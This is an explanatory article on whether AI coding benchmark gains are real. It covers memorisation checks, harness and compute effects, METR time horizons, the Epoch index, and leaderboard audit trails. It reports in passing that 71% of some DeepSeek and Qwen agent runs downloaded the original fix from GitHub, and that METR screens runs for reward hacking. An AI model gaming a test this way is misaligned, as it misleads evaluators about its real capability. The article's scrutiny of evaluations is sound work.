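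The comparison covers only one harness. Cuadron and Gupta also ran Opus 5.5 in three others on 58 chains and found no improvement, but they didn't run the two older models in those harnesses.

### What the memorisation checks leave open

Contamination is the most serious remaining explanation. Only one of the benchmark's 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) that Cuadron and Gupta compared, so nearly all of the original code could have been in the training data.

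To test for memorisation, each model was given the first 40% of a changed block of code from a reference patch and asked to continue it. Opus 4.8 reproduced 4.9% of the blocks almost word for word, Opus 5 reproduced 14.1% and Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2%. The models from other companies reproduced less than 2%. Memorisation therefore rises in the same order as the scores, as would be expected if it were causing the gains.

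Two further checks suggest that it isn't the main cause. In the first, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 27 blocks exactly, but when it worked on the corresponding requests in the benchmark, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the blocks' lines, so it wasn't simply copying them out.

The second check compares the share of chains each model completed in repositories whose code it had memorised with the share it completed in the rest. Opus 5.5's share was 4.6 points lower in the memorised repositories, with an interval from −17.6 to +7.9. Opus 5's was 8.9 points higher, with an interval from −4.6 to +21.9. Neither result rules out some benefit from memorisation, but we can estimate how large it might be. Opus 5 had memorised code from 33 of the 140 repositories. Even if that raised its score there by 21.9 points, the top of its interval, its overall score would rise by about 33/140 × 21.9,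 or five points, compared with its 22.4-point gain over Opus 4.8. The same calculation for Opus 5.5 gives about three points, which would be more than half of its lead over Opus 5.

This estimate assumes that memory did not help on the other repositories. A model might remember how a library's functions fit together without being able to reproduce the code, and the probe would not detect that. To rule out help from memory, someone would have to test the models on requests written after their training data ended.

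### How harnesses and computing limits move scores

Published comparisons differ widely on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a harness made by its developer, xAI, than with SWE-agent, a public harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the harness explained almost none of the variation in results.

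Liu and Han compared the effect of switching harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On the larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

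But some models did much better or worse in a particular harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. Its responses sometimes hit the length limit in OpenCode, where it couldn't continue them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a similar gap for the model Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi harness than in two others. So if a company changes the model and the harness together, the harness may have contributed to the change in score, even if the average effect of harnesses is near zero.

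Liu and Han also suggest that earlier studies found bigger effects because most ran each combination only once and some connected harnesses poorly to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

The choice of harness often affects cost more than it affects the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and it used 65 times as many input tokens in the lower-scoring harness.

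Computing limits can also affect scores. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which the harness shortened old tool output as the conversation grew. This roughly doubled the share of fail-to-pass tests passed when the model had a small context window, but made almost no difference when the window was large. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs by AI21 in which the resources given to each container affected the pass rate, even with the same model and harness.

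Internet access is another condition to hold constant when comparing models. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the original fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. If they had left access on for a new model and off for an old one, the difference in scores would not have shown that the new model was more capable.

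### METR's time horizons

Percentages on different benchmarks can't be compared with each other. METR's 50% time horizon instead measures capability as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It does not mean that the model can work on its own for that long, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculated the time-horizon figures it published until May 2026. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Several professionals tried each task, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, it relied on an expert's estimate. METR normally runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking before it calculates the result.

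METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 6 and β = 0.75, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model's 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

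A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

In early 2026, models began to exceed the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the interval was wide because the suite had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks were more often guesses, and the model could already do nearly everything in the suite. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper limit on the model's horizon (Understanding AI).

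The method of calculation also matters more for recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered these models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on the estimates for earlier models.

METR responded with a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include far longer tasks and some that require judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come without uncertainty intervals.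 In January, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for its whole series of models since 2019, so growth appears to have sped up.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect all models similarly, so it would have little effect on comparisons between them.

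Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. Equal steps in time horizon may not be equal steps in capability. In METR's data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models are long past that range, but difficulty may also rise unevenly among longer tasks.

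Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Models did worse on the new judgment tasks. For example, they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from another index rather than METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Still, a horizon of a week on METR's tasks is no reason to expect a model to do a week of a particular company's work.

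### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merges many benchmarks into one scale. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for a good score on a benchmark that is difficult for other strong models. The method can also compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough.

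Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a lucky result or a flaw in any one of them, but it doesn't help if many of them share a problem, such as contamination. The combined scale also has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR ties its scale to human time, which makes it easier to interpret, while Epoch gives up that advantage to include more benchmarks.

A single number can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index as it stood when GPT-6 Astra was in first place.

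| Model | Whole index | Software engineering only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's overall lead came partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. The second column would have been more useful to someone choosing a coding agent, though it covers only benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places on the index, but neither met Epoch's employee standard when Hong tested them on real work.

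### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Readers can rule out the rival explanations only if the evaluator publishes enough information. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the evaluator would report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would also report a separate score for that part.

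Current practice falls well short of this. OpenAI announced that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken but did not publish which tasks. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's scores on three versions of SWE-bench despite signs of memorisation on some problems, which it acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement. OpenAI also reported GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro with a similar note beside it.

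Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what was in the test. Without knowing the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than chance would explain. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the test would need about 750 independent tasks for the gain to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though a paired comparison might need fewer.

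This kind of audit trail covers the benchmark, but comparing models also requires details of the runs. *Position* recommends that leaderboards require the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset. Liu and Han would add a rerun to show how much the score varies when nothing changes. Results for each task would allow a paired comparison, and the number of attempts and total cost would show whether the new model had more chances.

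### The case for and against private tasks

Keeping the tasks secret is the most direct defence against contamination. A model can't memorise a solution that was never public, or download it during a test as the DeepSeek and Qwen models did. *Harness or Model?* used a private set of tasks for this reason.

But keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from auditing it, as with FrontierCode. If a private benchmark has faults like those outsiders found in SWE-bench, only its owner can find them, and the owner may be selling one of the models being tested.

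Private tasks may not stay private either. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's online service has to send the tasks to that company. METR therefore uses its private tasks only with services that agree not to retain the data, and this requirement can delay or prevent a test.

As a compromise, an organisation with no model to sell could own the tasks, and independent auditors could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The owner could also publish old tasks when it replaces them, so outsiders can check past scores.

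Cuadron and Gupta took the opposite approach and released everything, including the hidden tests and the record of every run. Anyone can now check their comparison of the three Opus models. But future models may train on the released tests, so a high BOBA-Bench score from a model released in 2027 will be weaker evidence of capability than the same score from Opus 5.5.
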